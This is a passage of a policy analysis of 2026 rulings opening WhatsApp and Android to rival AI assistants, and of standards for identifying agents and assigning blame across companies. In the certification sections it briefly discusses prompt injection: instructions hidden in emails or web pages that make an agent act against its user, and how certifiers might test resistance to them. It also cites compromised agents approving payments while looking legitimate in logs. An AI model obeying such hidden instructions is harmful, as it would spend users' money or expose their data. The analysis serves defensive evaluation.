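Ribera said that the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) noted that she gave no further details. Meta's prices in Brazil show how a fee could have this effect. Meta set the fee there at 6.25 US cents a reply from 11 March 2026, the same as its price for a marketing message, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update*. A Brazilian shop paid nothing until October for replies from its staff or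 from another company's AI. Since then it has paid 0.68 cents per reply after the first 1,000 each month.

If a shop earns $6 on an order and sends the customer two replies, those replies cost at most 1.4 cents at the shop's rate. Even at the AI company's rate they would cost 12.5 cents, about 2 per cent of what the shop earns. Someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day receives 300 replies a month, which would cost the AI company $18.75 in fees.

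Most people use assistants free of charge, so the maker has to cover the cost from advertising or from the few who subscribe. Write *r* for its average income per user each month, *c* for the cost of running the model for one reply, and *f* for Meta's fee. The maker loses money on a user who receives more than

*r* / (*c* + *f*)

replies a month. Take an invented income of $1 a user, and for *c* the 2 cents that Meta itself estimates for a simpler model. With no fee, the maker breaks even at 50 replies a month. At the ordinary business rate of 0.68 cents it breaks even at 37, and at the AI company's rate at 12. eWeek points out that a single chat can run to dozens of messages.

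Meta charges for each message, so an assistant's maker could reduce its fees by answering a question in one long message instead of three. If every user paid $20 a month, the maker would break even at 242 replies per user each month, so a paid service for moderate users might survive. The fee mostly excludes free assistants, and people usually try a new assistant for free. Meta AI would not have the same problem even if Meta charged it the full rate, because the money would stay within Meta.

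The comparison with the shop also shows that the fee covered more than the cost of carrying messages. Meta delivers a shop's reply in Brazil for 0.68 cents and charged an AI company about nine times as much. As with JPMorgan's fees for bank data, the price appears to depend on who the buyer is. A charge of 0.68 cents would have brought Meta some income and left most of the chatbot's margin intact.

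### Meta's objections

Meta's first objection was that assistants don't need WhatsApp. PYMNTS's *EU Tells Meta to Allow Room for Rival AI Assistants* quotes its statement that people can find them in app stores, on websites, on devices and through partnerships between companies. This is largely true of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people already use elsewhere, but less so of Luzia, a Spanish assistant that began as a WhatsApp contact. Small companies had the most to lose from the ban. The companies that complained to the Commission included the makers of Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

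Meta also said that chatbots strained an interface it had not designed for them. This is plausible, since chatbots exchange far more messages than shops. But Meta could have limited each provider's traffic or charged for the extra load. A price copied from marketing messages reflects what advertisers will pay for attention rather than the load on the system. Banning rivals also does not reduce the load from Meta's own assistant.

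The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. It rejected both arguments, along with Meta's claim that the fees had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta's third objection has grown stronger since June. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product free, in what it called "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". At the time, ordinary businesses in Europe also paid nothing for replies, so assistants were getting the same terms. On 1 October Meta began charging ordinary businesses for replies everywhere, while the order kept them free for AI assistants in Europe. Alibaba Cloud's *Rule updates* lists a price of 5.5 cents for service notices in Germany, and Meta now charges the same for replies. At that price, a hotel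 chain that sends 10,000 replies a month from one number would pay about $495, while an AI company sending as many would pay nothing.

Meta created this difference by raising its own prices, but a regulator might still find the difference hard to defend for several years. The Commission could have let Meta charge its ordinary rate for replies. But it would then have had to decide whether that rate was fair, and an interim order is meant to restore the earlier situation quickly.

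### Brazil and Türkiye

Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, in November 2025. On 12 January 2026 its investigators ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. Meta went to court and won a temporary suspension of the order, but a federal judge then rejected its claim. According to CADE, the judge reasoned that a ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp. In March the authority's tribunal upheld the order, and Meta started charging a week later.

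In May the tribunal ruled that the fee itself broke the order, because chatbots had previously worked without one, and upheld a daily fine. Carlos Jacques, the commissioner who led the case, objected that treating a chatbot's replies as marketing messages materially changed the conditions of access. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October, still listed a charge for Brazil.

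Türkiye's authority announced its own order on 5 June and gave Meta one month to open WhatsApp to competing chatbots, as Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye opens probe into Meta's AI practices, imposes interim measure* (2026) reported. Meta's price page lists 15 October as the start of free access there, more than four months after the announcement.

The ban remains except where a law or an authority requires access. Meta applies its rules by the country code of the user's phone number, so in October a company could offer its assistant to people with Spanish numbers without paying Meta, had to pay to serve people with Brazilian numbers, and could not serve people with Mexican numbers. A company that wants to offer one product in Spain and Latin America has to plan for all three situations.

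### Interim orders in a fast market

The Commission rarely uses interim measures. Before Meta, it had last used them in 2019, against the chip maker Broadcom. *A rare show of force*, an analysis by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, suggests that an earlier failure discouraged the Commission. In 2001 it ordered IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, to license the structure of its data to competitors, but an EU court suspended the order.

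The Meta order came almost eight months after Meta announced the new terms and nearly five months after the ban took full effect. That is fast for a European antitrust case, but AI companies may release several models in that time. The prospect of an order changed Meta's behavior sooner. Meta replaced the ban with a fee within a month of the first charges and dropped the fee eight days after the hearing. By June, the order's main effect was to turn a one-month offer into an obligation that lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029.

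Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not itself suspend an order, and in October Meta's price page still showed free access throughout the area. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, written in July, found no public confirmation that Meta was complying, so the page is the best available evidence that it is.

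An order to reopen the interface can't make companies return. OpenAI and Microsoft took ChatGPT and Copilot off WhatsApp in January, and in June WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* reported that neither had confirmed a return. Both can reach Europeans through their own apps, so they had little reason to hurry. A small company has more to gain from WhatsApp but also risks more by relying on it, because Meta could charge again if it wins its appeal or the investigation clears it.

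The order also covers only what the API did in October 2025. The Commission opened Meta's existing service but not future ones, whereas the FCC opened AOL's future services and left its existing one closed. Ribera stressed that Meta did not have to build anything new. Rival assistants can therefore answer questions in WhatsApp, but the order gives them no right to the deeper access that Meta can give its own assistant.

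Even if the Commission's order proved mistaken, it would do less damage than wrongly waiting would have done. If Meta wins, it will have carried some competitors' messages for free for up to three years, which a company of its size can easily afford. If the Commission had waited and then won, some start-ups that needed WhatsApp might already have closed.

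## The EU order opening Android to rival AI assistants

The WhatsApp order only required Meta to restore an existing interface. Five weeks later, on 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to build new ones. About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have phones that run Google's Android, where Google's assistant, Gemini, can do things that assistants users install themselves cannot. Google must now give rivals the same access for free, but it may require them to pass a safety check before they get the most powerful parts of it.

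### One request on an Android phone

Suppose the traveller is cooking, with her phone on the counter and its screen off. She asks the phone to tell her sister when her flight lands and to book a taxi from the airport.

Users can start Gemini by voice because a low-power chip in the phone, the digital signal processor, listens all the time for the phrase "Hey Google". The economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, writes that Google has kept other companies' assistants from using that chip. Someone who prefers another assistant has to pick up the phone and open that assistant's app. The other shortcut, a long press on the home button or on the bar that replaces it, starts Gemini or another Google tool, which also receives the contents of the screen.

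The assistant then needs the flight number, which is in an email. Android has a store called AppSearch, where apps can put data for an assistant to search. Google gives access only to the default assistant, and there can be only one default at a time. A rival installed alongside Gemini can't use the store, so the traveller has to find the number herself or connect the rival to her email account separately.

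To send the message, Gemini uses a function that the messaging app's developer has published for assistants, much as a company publishes tools through MCP. If the taxi app has no such function, Gemini can open it in a separate virtual window and tap through the booking, as the Doubao phone's assistant would, while the traveller uses her phone for something else. Google calls this Computer Control and reserves it for its own services.

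All of this uses the phone's processor and memory. Android limits what an ordinary app can do in the background, so a rival assistant might stop halfway through the taxi booking. Google's small AI model, Gemini Nano, runs on the phone and works offline. Scott Morton writes that Google reserves for itself the system service that hosts this model. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), a set of questions and answers on the case, however, describes the model as already open to other companies, which lack only a guarantee of equal performance.

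Google denies that Android shuts rivals out. Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and similar apps on Android every day. Phone makers can also build other companies' assistants more deeply into their phones, and Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* stresses that they vet those assistants first. But a newcomer needs a phone maker's agreement for this deeper integration, as ByteDance needed ZTE's.

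### What Google must open

Google's duty to share Android's features comes from Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission can spell out what this duty requires of a particular company in a "specification" decision. According to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), such a decision is binding, but it involves no fine and no finding that the company has broken the law. The Commission opened the Android proceedings in January 2026, with six months to finish them, and published draft measures in April.

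The final measures cover 11 features, which follow the four stages of the traveller's request.

| Stage | No certification needed | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Being summoned | Home button or navigation bar; wake word | |
| Seeing context | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Data that apps store on the phone; continuous personalised suggestions |
| Acting | | Tasks that apps offer to assistants; operating apps through their screens; changing system settings |
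| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models; the assistant's own models; running in the background | |

*Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, counts 12 features because it lists access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Calendar, separately. The Commission treats that access as part of the tasks that apps offer to assistants. By the same count, the April draft had 13 features. The one dropped from the draft would have let any app contribute to Android's automatic suggestions, such as showing a flight number when a friend asks for it. Rival assistants will still be able to make their own suggestions.

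Each app's developer chooses which tasks to offer assistants. When an assistant operates an app through its screen, the Commission's explanation mentions only the user's consent, while the Chinese guidelines on agents also call for the app's permission.

Several terms address the risk that Google gives its rivals a poor connection, a risk Crémer and colleagues described for Internet backbones. Rivals' access must work as well as Google's own, without cumbersome settings, and must not depend on being the default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give it to rivals at the same time. Google must also do the work of providing this access on every manufacturer's Android phones and cannot pass that work on to manufacturers. It bears the whole cost *K* and receives no payment *P*, so it had little reason to offer such terms voluntarily.

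Google must open the features in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Until then, a user may have to give up "Hey Google" to summon ChatGPT by voice. The April draft had set most of the deadlines at 1 January 2027.

Other changes from the draft make it harder for outsiders to check Google's work. The draft promised to publish a version of every progress report, but the final measures promise this only for the last report on each feature. The draft also told Google to create or open an API for rivals' wake words, while the final text requires only that rivals be able to register a wake word. Wolters Kluwer prefers the draft, because anyone can call an API and compare what it does with its documentation. The looser wording lets Google use a better method if it finds one.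 But even the draft set no performance figures for wake words, as an earlier Wolters Kluwer analysis pointed out, whereas a Commission decision on Apple gave explicit figures for the delay and capacity of a Wi-Fi connection.

### Who certifies an assistant

An assistant with all five restricted features could search what other apps have stored, operate those apps and change the phone's settings. Google may therefore limit these features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards, but it may not add commercial conditions.

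The measures, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, describe the standards in general terms. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what its user wants, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant withstands attack.

Google has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. Each assessment may take at most four weeks. A developer that applies on the first day and fails would have about nine weeks to fix the problem and pass before the August deadline.

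Developers can apply for certification to Google or to an outside "trusted certification authority". Wolters Kluwer reports that Google approves these authorities, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Kleidermacher and Liderman, however, describe the authorities as working without any oversight by Google. They may mean that an authority could admit an assistant without asking Google first, but their description looks overstated because Wolters Kluwer cites numbered paragraphs of the measures for Google's powers.

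Google therefore has much influence over whether ChatGPT can do on Android what Gemini does. Without the restricted features, a rival assistant could hear the traveller's request but not look up her flight in the shared store or book her taxi. Wolters Kluwer objects that nobody can test the conditions as they could test an API. If Google rejected an assistant as inadequately hardened, the Commission would need people to review the case, and Gemini would keep its lead in the meantime. Wolters Kluwer also complains that the measures don't define how strong the evidence for a suspension must be, and that Google's automated checks have flagged harmless apps before.

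The reasoning condition is odd for a safety test, because a simple assistant that only booked taxis might be safer than a more capable one and still fail it. The condition may serve to define an AI assistant, since other kinds of service have their own application process.

An assistant that is refused certification may still be usable on Android phones. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that the measures also require a way for users to bypass certification and let any app control their screens. If so, the certificate is closer to a quality mark than a licence, and its effect depends heavily on how many warnings users see when they bypass it. The Commission's explanation of the scheme also leaves open who pays if a certified assistant makes a mistake, such as booking the wrong taxi.

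### An assistant and an earphone

In March 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open iPhones to other companies' connected devices, such as earphones and smartwatches. In that decision, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, the Commission held that a gatekeeper cannot choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7). Apple could not restrict other companies just because it did not trust them, since trust was "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control". It also held that a gatekeeper could restrict access to protect the integrity of its system, but not for security or privacy in general. Sixteen months later the Commission is allowing Google to judge developers' procedures and to set privacy and security standards.

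According to Wolters Kluwer, the likelier explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk, which answers much of Wolters Kluwer's own criticism well. A badly made earphone might leak what it hears. An assistant that can operate every app can read a user's email, write to their contacts and spend their money, and an instruction hidden in a message could make it act against the user. An earphone also works much the same a year after testing, whereas an assistant's behaviour depends on what it reads, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months. A certificate for one version would soon be out of date, so a certifier has to examine the developer as well as the product.

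This argument supports having a certificate, and even judging a company's procedures, but it isn't a reason for Google to choose the certifiers and the appeals body.

### Google's objections and its appeal

Google thinks the safeguards are too weak. Kleidermacher and Liderman object most to the features that need no certificate, above all continuous input from the microphone, camera and screen, which they say spyware authors want. Under the measures, rivals get this input on the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google's own services. Google has the stronger argument here, because consent offers little protection when a scammer is on the phone talking someone through the permission screens. The certificate rules also seem inconsistent, since an assistant may need a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to monitor what the screen shows.

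The statistics in the post are less persuasive. The $442 billion that people lost to scams in one year covers fraud of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much harm rival assistants would add. Twelve security specialists signed in support, several of them from testing laboratories and certification bodies such as DEKRA, Applus+ and TrustCB, which could earn money from certifying assistants. They backed only a call for closer consultation with security experts, whereas Google wants to keep final control over approving, suspending and removing assistants.

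DEKRA also sees a conflict with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The act requires makers of digital products to limit the products' exposure to attack, while the Android measures open powerful functions to more companies. Certification is one way to reconcile the two, if the certifiers know what to test for.

Google has appealed to the EU's General Court against the Android decision and a second one on sharing search data, Sood (2026) reported on 29 September in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*. Google argues that the orders would weaken privacy and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also argues Android is already open. The warning of irreversible harm was about people's search queries,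 not assistants. The 2027 deadline stands unless the court intervenes.

### Whether rivals will gain from it

Scott Morton sees the decision as a way to avoid a long antitrust case that would probably fail. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them. She compares Gemini's position with that of Google Search. Google paid Apple about 36 per cent of search revenue to be the default on Apple devices, and required makers of Google-certified Android phones to preinstall its search app. In August 2024 an American court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through such agreements, because they denied rivals the queries needed to improve their search engines. Assistants also improve with users' requests, and Scott Morton fears that Google could come to dominate this market even faster.

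ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people without deep access to their phones, which suggests that the market for AI assistants is harder for one company to dominate than search was. But ChatGPT grew mainly by answering questions, and an assistant that books taxis depends much more on the operating system.

Scott Morton also expects more investment in European AI companies. American start-ups get 61 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, while EU start-ups get 6 per cent. Guaranteed access to Android phones would make it more attractive to found an AI company in Europe, though she does not estimate by how much. She was writing about the April draft, which already let Google set some eligibility criteria. But a start-up that depends on a certificate from Google, or from a body Google approves, has less certainty than she hoped for.

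ITIF (2026), a think tank in Washington, argued that the draft measures would discourage companies from innovating on Android and would regulate Google like a public utility. Apple (2026) objected that the Commission was demanding that rivals be allowed to use Android features in ways that Google itself does not. Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act also binds Apple, which in June held back its new AI version of Siri in the EU, citing the Act. Apple's new models are based on Gemini, so Scott Morton wants a separate investigation into whether Apple's partnership with Google could close iPhones to rivals as well.

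Another risk is that few companies will use the access. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on a blog that mostly covers Apple, notes that Apple had to allow other companies' browser engines on iPhones in the EU and built the interfaces for them, yet nobody has released such an engine. The post predicts the same for Android, because the access will exist on only one operating system in one region. It says that Google might otherwise demote Gemini to an ordinary app in Europe. The first prediction is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the work involved. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude can extend their existing Android apps, while a browser company would have to maintain a whole engine for the EU alone. The post also says that Google may not apply any checks to rival assistants, which is wrong for the five restricted features.

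### What an independent certifier would need

If Google approves the certifiers and picks the appeals body, the certifiers depend on the company whose competitors they test. In open banking, a public authority keeps the register of approved firms, and the Commission or another public body could do the same for certifiers. Someone would also have to pay for the tests, and a fee that is trivial for OpenAI could deter a five-person company, even though Google is not allowed to charge for the access itself.

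A certifier also needs a pass mark, which "adequately hardened" does not supply. Suppose it hides 1,000 malicious instructions in emails and web pages, and the assistant obeys none of them. The true rate of failure could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, since a test of *n* attempts without a failure can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly

3 / *n*.

If a million people's assistants each encountered one such instruction a month, up to 3,000 might follow it. Lowering that figure to 30 would require a test with 100,000 attempts and no failures, and real attackers would keep inventing instructions the test didn't include.

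No particular rate is obviously adequate, but the certifier could run the same attacks on Gemini and require rivals to do about as well. Google then could not raise the standard beyond what its own assistant achieves. This would also fit the rule that the conditions must not discriminate. The certifier would still have to use judgement when a rival did somewhat worse than Gemini against one kind of attack and better against another, and it would have to publish its reasons.

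Technical standards for such tests are at an early stage. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that ETSI, a European standards organisation, published its baseline security requirements for AI only in December 2025, and that these do not yet cover the risks specific to agents. Google will therefore write the first version of the criteria largely from its own experience. Other companies and the Commission can comment on the draft, but the final terms will follow within three months at most.

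Finally, a certifier would need to know about attacks that happen after it has issued a certificate. Google and the phone makers are best placed to detect these because they collect security data from phones in use. Kleidermacher and Liderman give this as a reason for Google to have the last word, but it is at least as good a reason to make Google share the data with the certifier. Google could still suspend an assistant immediately in an emergency, as long as it had to show the certifier its evidence within days and the assistant's developer could respond.

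## Identifying agents and assigning blame across companies

Certification happens before an agent is deployed. If something then goes wrong, someone has to establish which agent acted, for whom and on what instructions, and several companies may each have part of that information.

Suppose a traveller asks company A's assistant for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Thursday 14 May for at most €200. The assistant passes the request to company B's travel agent, which is also software. Company C charges her card €180, but the ticket is for Friday 15 May. She may have typed the wrong date, or A's AI model may have misread the right one. B's agent may have found Thursday full, proposed Friday and taken a vague reply from A's assistant as a yes. A fault in B's software may have changed the date on its way to the airline. C did nothing wrong but may hear about the mistake first, because the traveller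 will probably dispute the charge.

An investigator would look for the point at which the 14th became the 15th. This requires the traveller's own words from A, the messages between A and B, and the order B sent to the airline. The messages are the most useful because A and B should both have copies, so neither can easily rewrite them. If A's messages ask for the 14th throughout, the fault lies with B or the airline. If A's first message asks for the 15th, the investigator needs to check what the traveller typed. How the companies are connected determines how many of these records the investigator can get.

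| | Screen-driven access | Closed platform | Shared protocol with agent identifiers and linked logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's record | Her request, the screens and each click | Her request and the messages to B | The same, under a shared reference number |
| B's record | A logged-in customer chose 15 May | A booking from A's account on the platform | A request from A's assistant for this traveller, under the same number |
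| C's record | An ordinary card payment | A payment tied to the booking | A payment under the same number |
| Who can reconstruct the chain | Only A, if it kept its records | The platform's owner | Anyone to whom all three show their entries |

With screen-driven access, B and C see no sign of an agent. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which a group of identity specialists prepared for the US standards institute, explains that an agent using a person's login leaves the same log entries as the person, so an investigator cannot tell which of them acted. Members of the group reported that assistants at private equity firms read email and documents with partners' logins, and that insurers' agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. In the booking example, only A would have evidence of whether it made a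 mistake. Even A may have little, because a company that takes privacy seriously deletes screenshots of its customers' accounts soon after use.

On a closed platform, A, B and C all work inside one company's system, as the mini-programs in WeChat do. The owner handles the messages and the payment, so it can compare them within minutes and refund the traveller. Everyone else has to accept its account of what happened. If A's assistant is the owner's product, the owner also decides whether its own product was at fault.

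Companies can link their logs without a central owner. Each company keeps its own log, writes the same reference number beside every entry about a booking, and passes the number on with its requests. If one company drops the number or refuses to show its entries, the others can't trace the whole booking.

### The case for a closed platform

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of freedom that agents might have. Communication is "unscripted" if agents can discuss anything without a fixed format, which AI models and protocols now make possible. It is "unrestricted" if any agent may deal with any other, which depends on the companies that control the agents. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, expect some large firms to offer free assistants that can deal only with approved agents, much as phone makers run app stores.

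They see real benefits in these "agentic walled gardens". The owner can keep out fraudulent or badly made agents, help users find and rate the others, and insure users against an agent's mistakes. If one booking in 500 goes wrong and costs €150 to put right, insurance costs 30 cents a booking. The owner can calculate this from its own records, add it to its commission and expel an agent whose bookings fail too often. An outside insurer covering dealings between A, B and C would lack both the records and the power to expel agents.

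The drawback is that a few owners could take much of the profit and hold back competitors. Users might also need separate assistants for work and home that cannot coordinate. Rothschild and colleagues describe an alternative, an open "web of agents" in which assistants act like browsers and businesses' agents act like websites. Anyone could join, so competition would be stronger, but companies and governments would have to agree on standards and on ways to find agents and decide which to trust.

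The benefits of a closed platform come mostly from complete records and the power to exclude bad agents, and an organization that doesn't sell an assistant could have both. British open banking uses a public register to screen firms, and the law determines who refunds a customer. Rothschild and colleagues expect that travel intermediaries may still be useful for trip insurance and settling disputes, and that they would compete fiercely because customers could switch easily. Such an intermediary could serve an open network if it could obtain the records.

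### Attributing actions, shaping dealings and undoing harm

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe what an open network would need. They define "agent infrastructure" as shared systems outside the agents that influence how agents interact with the world. In their road safety analogy, improving the agent itself is like training drivers, and infrastructure is like traffic lights and speed cameras.

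Some of this infrastructure would tie actions to a responsible party. "Identity binding" verifies a person or company and links it to an agent, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only in a dispute. A certificate could add claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a person supervises it. An agent identifier would carry this information and distinguish each running copy of an agent, since the same software serves many users. In the booking, B could use it to confirm that it is dealing with A's assistant acting for this particular traveller. If the assistant had started other agents to search for fares, the identifier could link them to it as well. Chan and colleagues point out that login tokens cannot do this, because each works with one service and does not connect an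 agent's dealings with B to its dealings with C.

Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often failed to check them. A 2009 study found that sites TRUSTe had certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from certification.

A service could also give agents a separate "agent channel", which it could close during an attack without shutting out people. An "oversight layer" would detect doubtful actions and let someone step in, for instance by asking the traveller to confirm a date that did not match her request. A commitment device, such as an escrow account, could hold her €180 until she had seen the ticket.

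The remaining proposals deal with harm after it has happened. Agents and people would be able to report incidents, and "rollbacks" would cancel an action. Human customers already have a similar right in the United States, where airlines must let them cancel or hold a booking free of charge for 24 hours if they make it at least a week before the flight. Chan and colleagues expect sellers to resist rollbacks because cancellations make demand harder to predict. Easy refunds could also make developers and users careless, so the researchers suggest insurance with a premium or a deductible.

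An identifier is useful only if other companies recognise it, but A could add a confirmation step immediately without anyone else's agreement. That step would be the easiest way to prevent this mistake, provided the traveller read what she was confirming. Better attribution would not decide who pays, a question Chan and colleagues leave to the law.

### Incompatible identifiers and poor ones

Chan and colleagues warn that companies may build identifier systems that do not recognise one another. They compare this to a restaurant being unable to move its Yelp profile and reviews to Google. Such systems would suit a dominant company, which could make its own agents look trustworthy and leave competitors' agents without a record. If B accepted only identifiers from the largest assistant makers, A would have to join their system or send its assistant to B's website in disguise.

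A single system carries the opposite risk, because companies may all adopt an insecure one and then find it hard to leave. Chan and colleagues' example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send Internet traffic. Any network can claim a route to any address, and the protocol does not verify the claim. In 2008 a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally sent out a false route that took YouTube offline worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version because the first to switch gain little until others follow.

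Chan and colleagues therefore want infrastructure to have update procedures from the start. MCP adopted one in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), maintainers must now keep a feature in the specification for at least twelve months after announcing that they plan to drop it. This makes changes easier to plan, but does not force anyone to install the new version.

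### What the standards provide in late 2026

MCP has detailed rules for how an application obtains a user's permission, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes them optional. A server that follows them receives a token from the traveller's application. It must check that the token is meant for it and must not pass it on to other services. If B runs such a server, it cannot use the traveller's permission elsewhere, which protects her if someone hacks B. But because the token stops at B, it cannot be used to trace a request from A through B to C.

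Applications should also give their name with every request, although the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require it. Each application writes its own name, so the name is no better proof of identity than the browser label Perplexity's Comet used to pass as Chrome. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorisation in that version and concludes that they clarify established login practice without introducing new concepts. According to the protocol's blog, an official extension, stable since June, lets an organisation decide centrally which MCP servers its staff can use, but this does not help a private traveller dealing with three unrelated companies.

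Practice is weaker than the specification. In 2025 the security firm Astrix examined about 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 53 per cent relied on fixed, long-lived keys. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, the login standard that MCP's authorisation rules build on. The survey predates the latest rules, and large companies' servers probably do better. But in March 2026 the OpenID Foundation's group still reported that companies were storing tokens for their agents that lasted four months, although it recommends lifetimes of minutes.

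Signatures on A2A agent cards let company A's assistant check company B's card, but B must use an ordinary login to learn who sent the assistant. Signing is optional, and there is no published count of how many agents sign their cards.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, is the standard that comes closest to recording what the traveller wanted. It uses "mandates", which are signed statements of what a customer has allowed. If the traveller won't be present for the purchase, she signs an instruction in advance, such as Lisbon to Oslo on 14 May for at most €200. If she approves the purchase herself, B signs the exact offer and she signs it too. The payment company and her bank receive another mandate showing that an agent took part. A mandate for the 14th and a ticket for the 15th would together show that the traveller was not to blame, without anyone opening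 A's or B's logs.

But A's assistant may draft the text she signs. If it writes the 15th and she approves without reading, the mandate becomes evidence against her. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people who receive constant requests for approval learn to click "allow" by reflex. Google and PayPal are building the protocol into shopping agents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, but neither company has published figures on how many purchases use mandates.

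Standards bodies are still working on identification across companies. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two groups at the IETF. Web Bot Auth is developing a cryptographic method for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. The AI Preferences group is working on a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but its work does not cover enforcement or identification. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests with a method similar to Web Bot Auth's. The signature identifies OpenAI's agent, but not the person using the agent.

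The hardest case is a request that passes through several agents. In the OpenID Foundation group's example, a person's request goes through her own agent and a specialised one before reaching an outside service, which may see only that "Agent D" is asking. The group concluded that existing token formats do not cleanly record where such a request began. It recommends giving every agent its own credentials, linked to the person or organisation it acts for, and proposes OpenID Federation, the foundation's own system for deciding which credential issuers to trust. NIST's post cites a draft called Transaction Tokens, which would carry permission along a chain of calls. However, the draft is intended for services within one trusted domain, so it would not by itself connect agents run by different companies.

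NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project for agents inside companies. It left external agents from untrusted sources for later, and A's assistant is such an agent to B. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and in November *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the project as planned.

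In September, NIST (2026) finished guidelines on protecting login tokens from misuse, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for agent identity. In an August post, NIST acknowledged that businesses have little control over the agents that consumers bring. The FIDO Alliance, which writes standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at credentials that link an agent to its user, but NIST described this work as in its early phases.

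### Logs and incident reports

Companies can already write technical logs in a common format. MCP's July version phases out its own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. That version also documents how to attach a reference number to each request, using a format that the W3C, the main standards body for the web, finalized in 2020. If A, B and C all used this format, the number would link their logs as in the last column of the table. But MCP does not require the number, and B can drop or replace it before calling C.

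These formats mostly record which program called which, when, and whether the call failed. No widely adopted standard covers how A must record what the traveller asked for, or when B must show A its entries. Booth, Fisher and colleagues raised tamper-proof logging of an agent's actions and intent as an open question. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Even a complete log may mislead if someone has hijacked the agent. Enterprise Security Tech reported that 2026 guidance from American and allied security agencies describes compromised agents approving payments while looking legitimate in the logs.

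Companies have no common format for exchanging incident reports. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common framework with 29 criteria, but it is mainly meant to let governments and others compare AI incidents, and booking the wrong flight would hardly count as one. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting schemes collected reports only from people and that no government or industry had committed to responding.

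Reporting mistakes would matter even when each one is small. Suppose B's agent gets the date wrong in one booking in 1,000, and 20 assistants each send it 500 bookings a month. On average, ten travellers a month receive the wrong ticket, but each assistant's maker sees only one case every two months and may blame its own model. B handled all ten bookings but will not notice the pattern unless it receives the complaints. If the assistants' makers pooled their reports, they could find the fault within a month or two.

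A company can publish a protocol without revealing anything about its past conduct, but sharing its logs could reveal, for example, that its model had been misreading dates for weeks. Customers might then use the logs to sue, and competitors might advertise the error. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, which aviation uses, to ease companies' fear of damage to their reputations.

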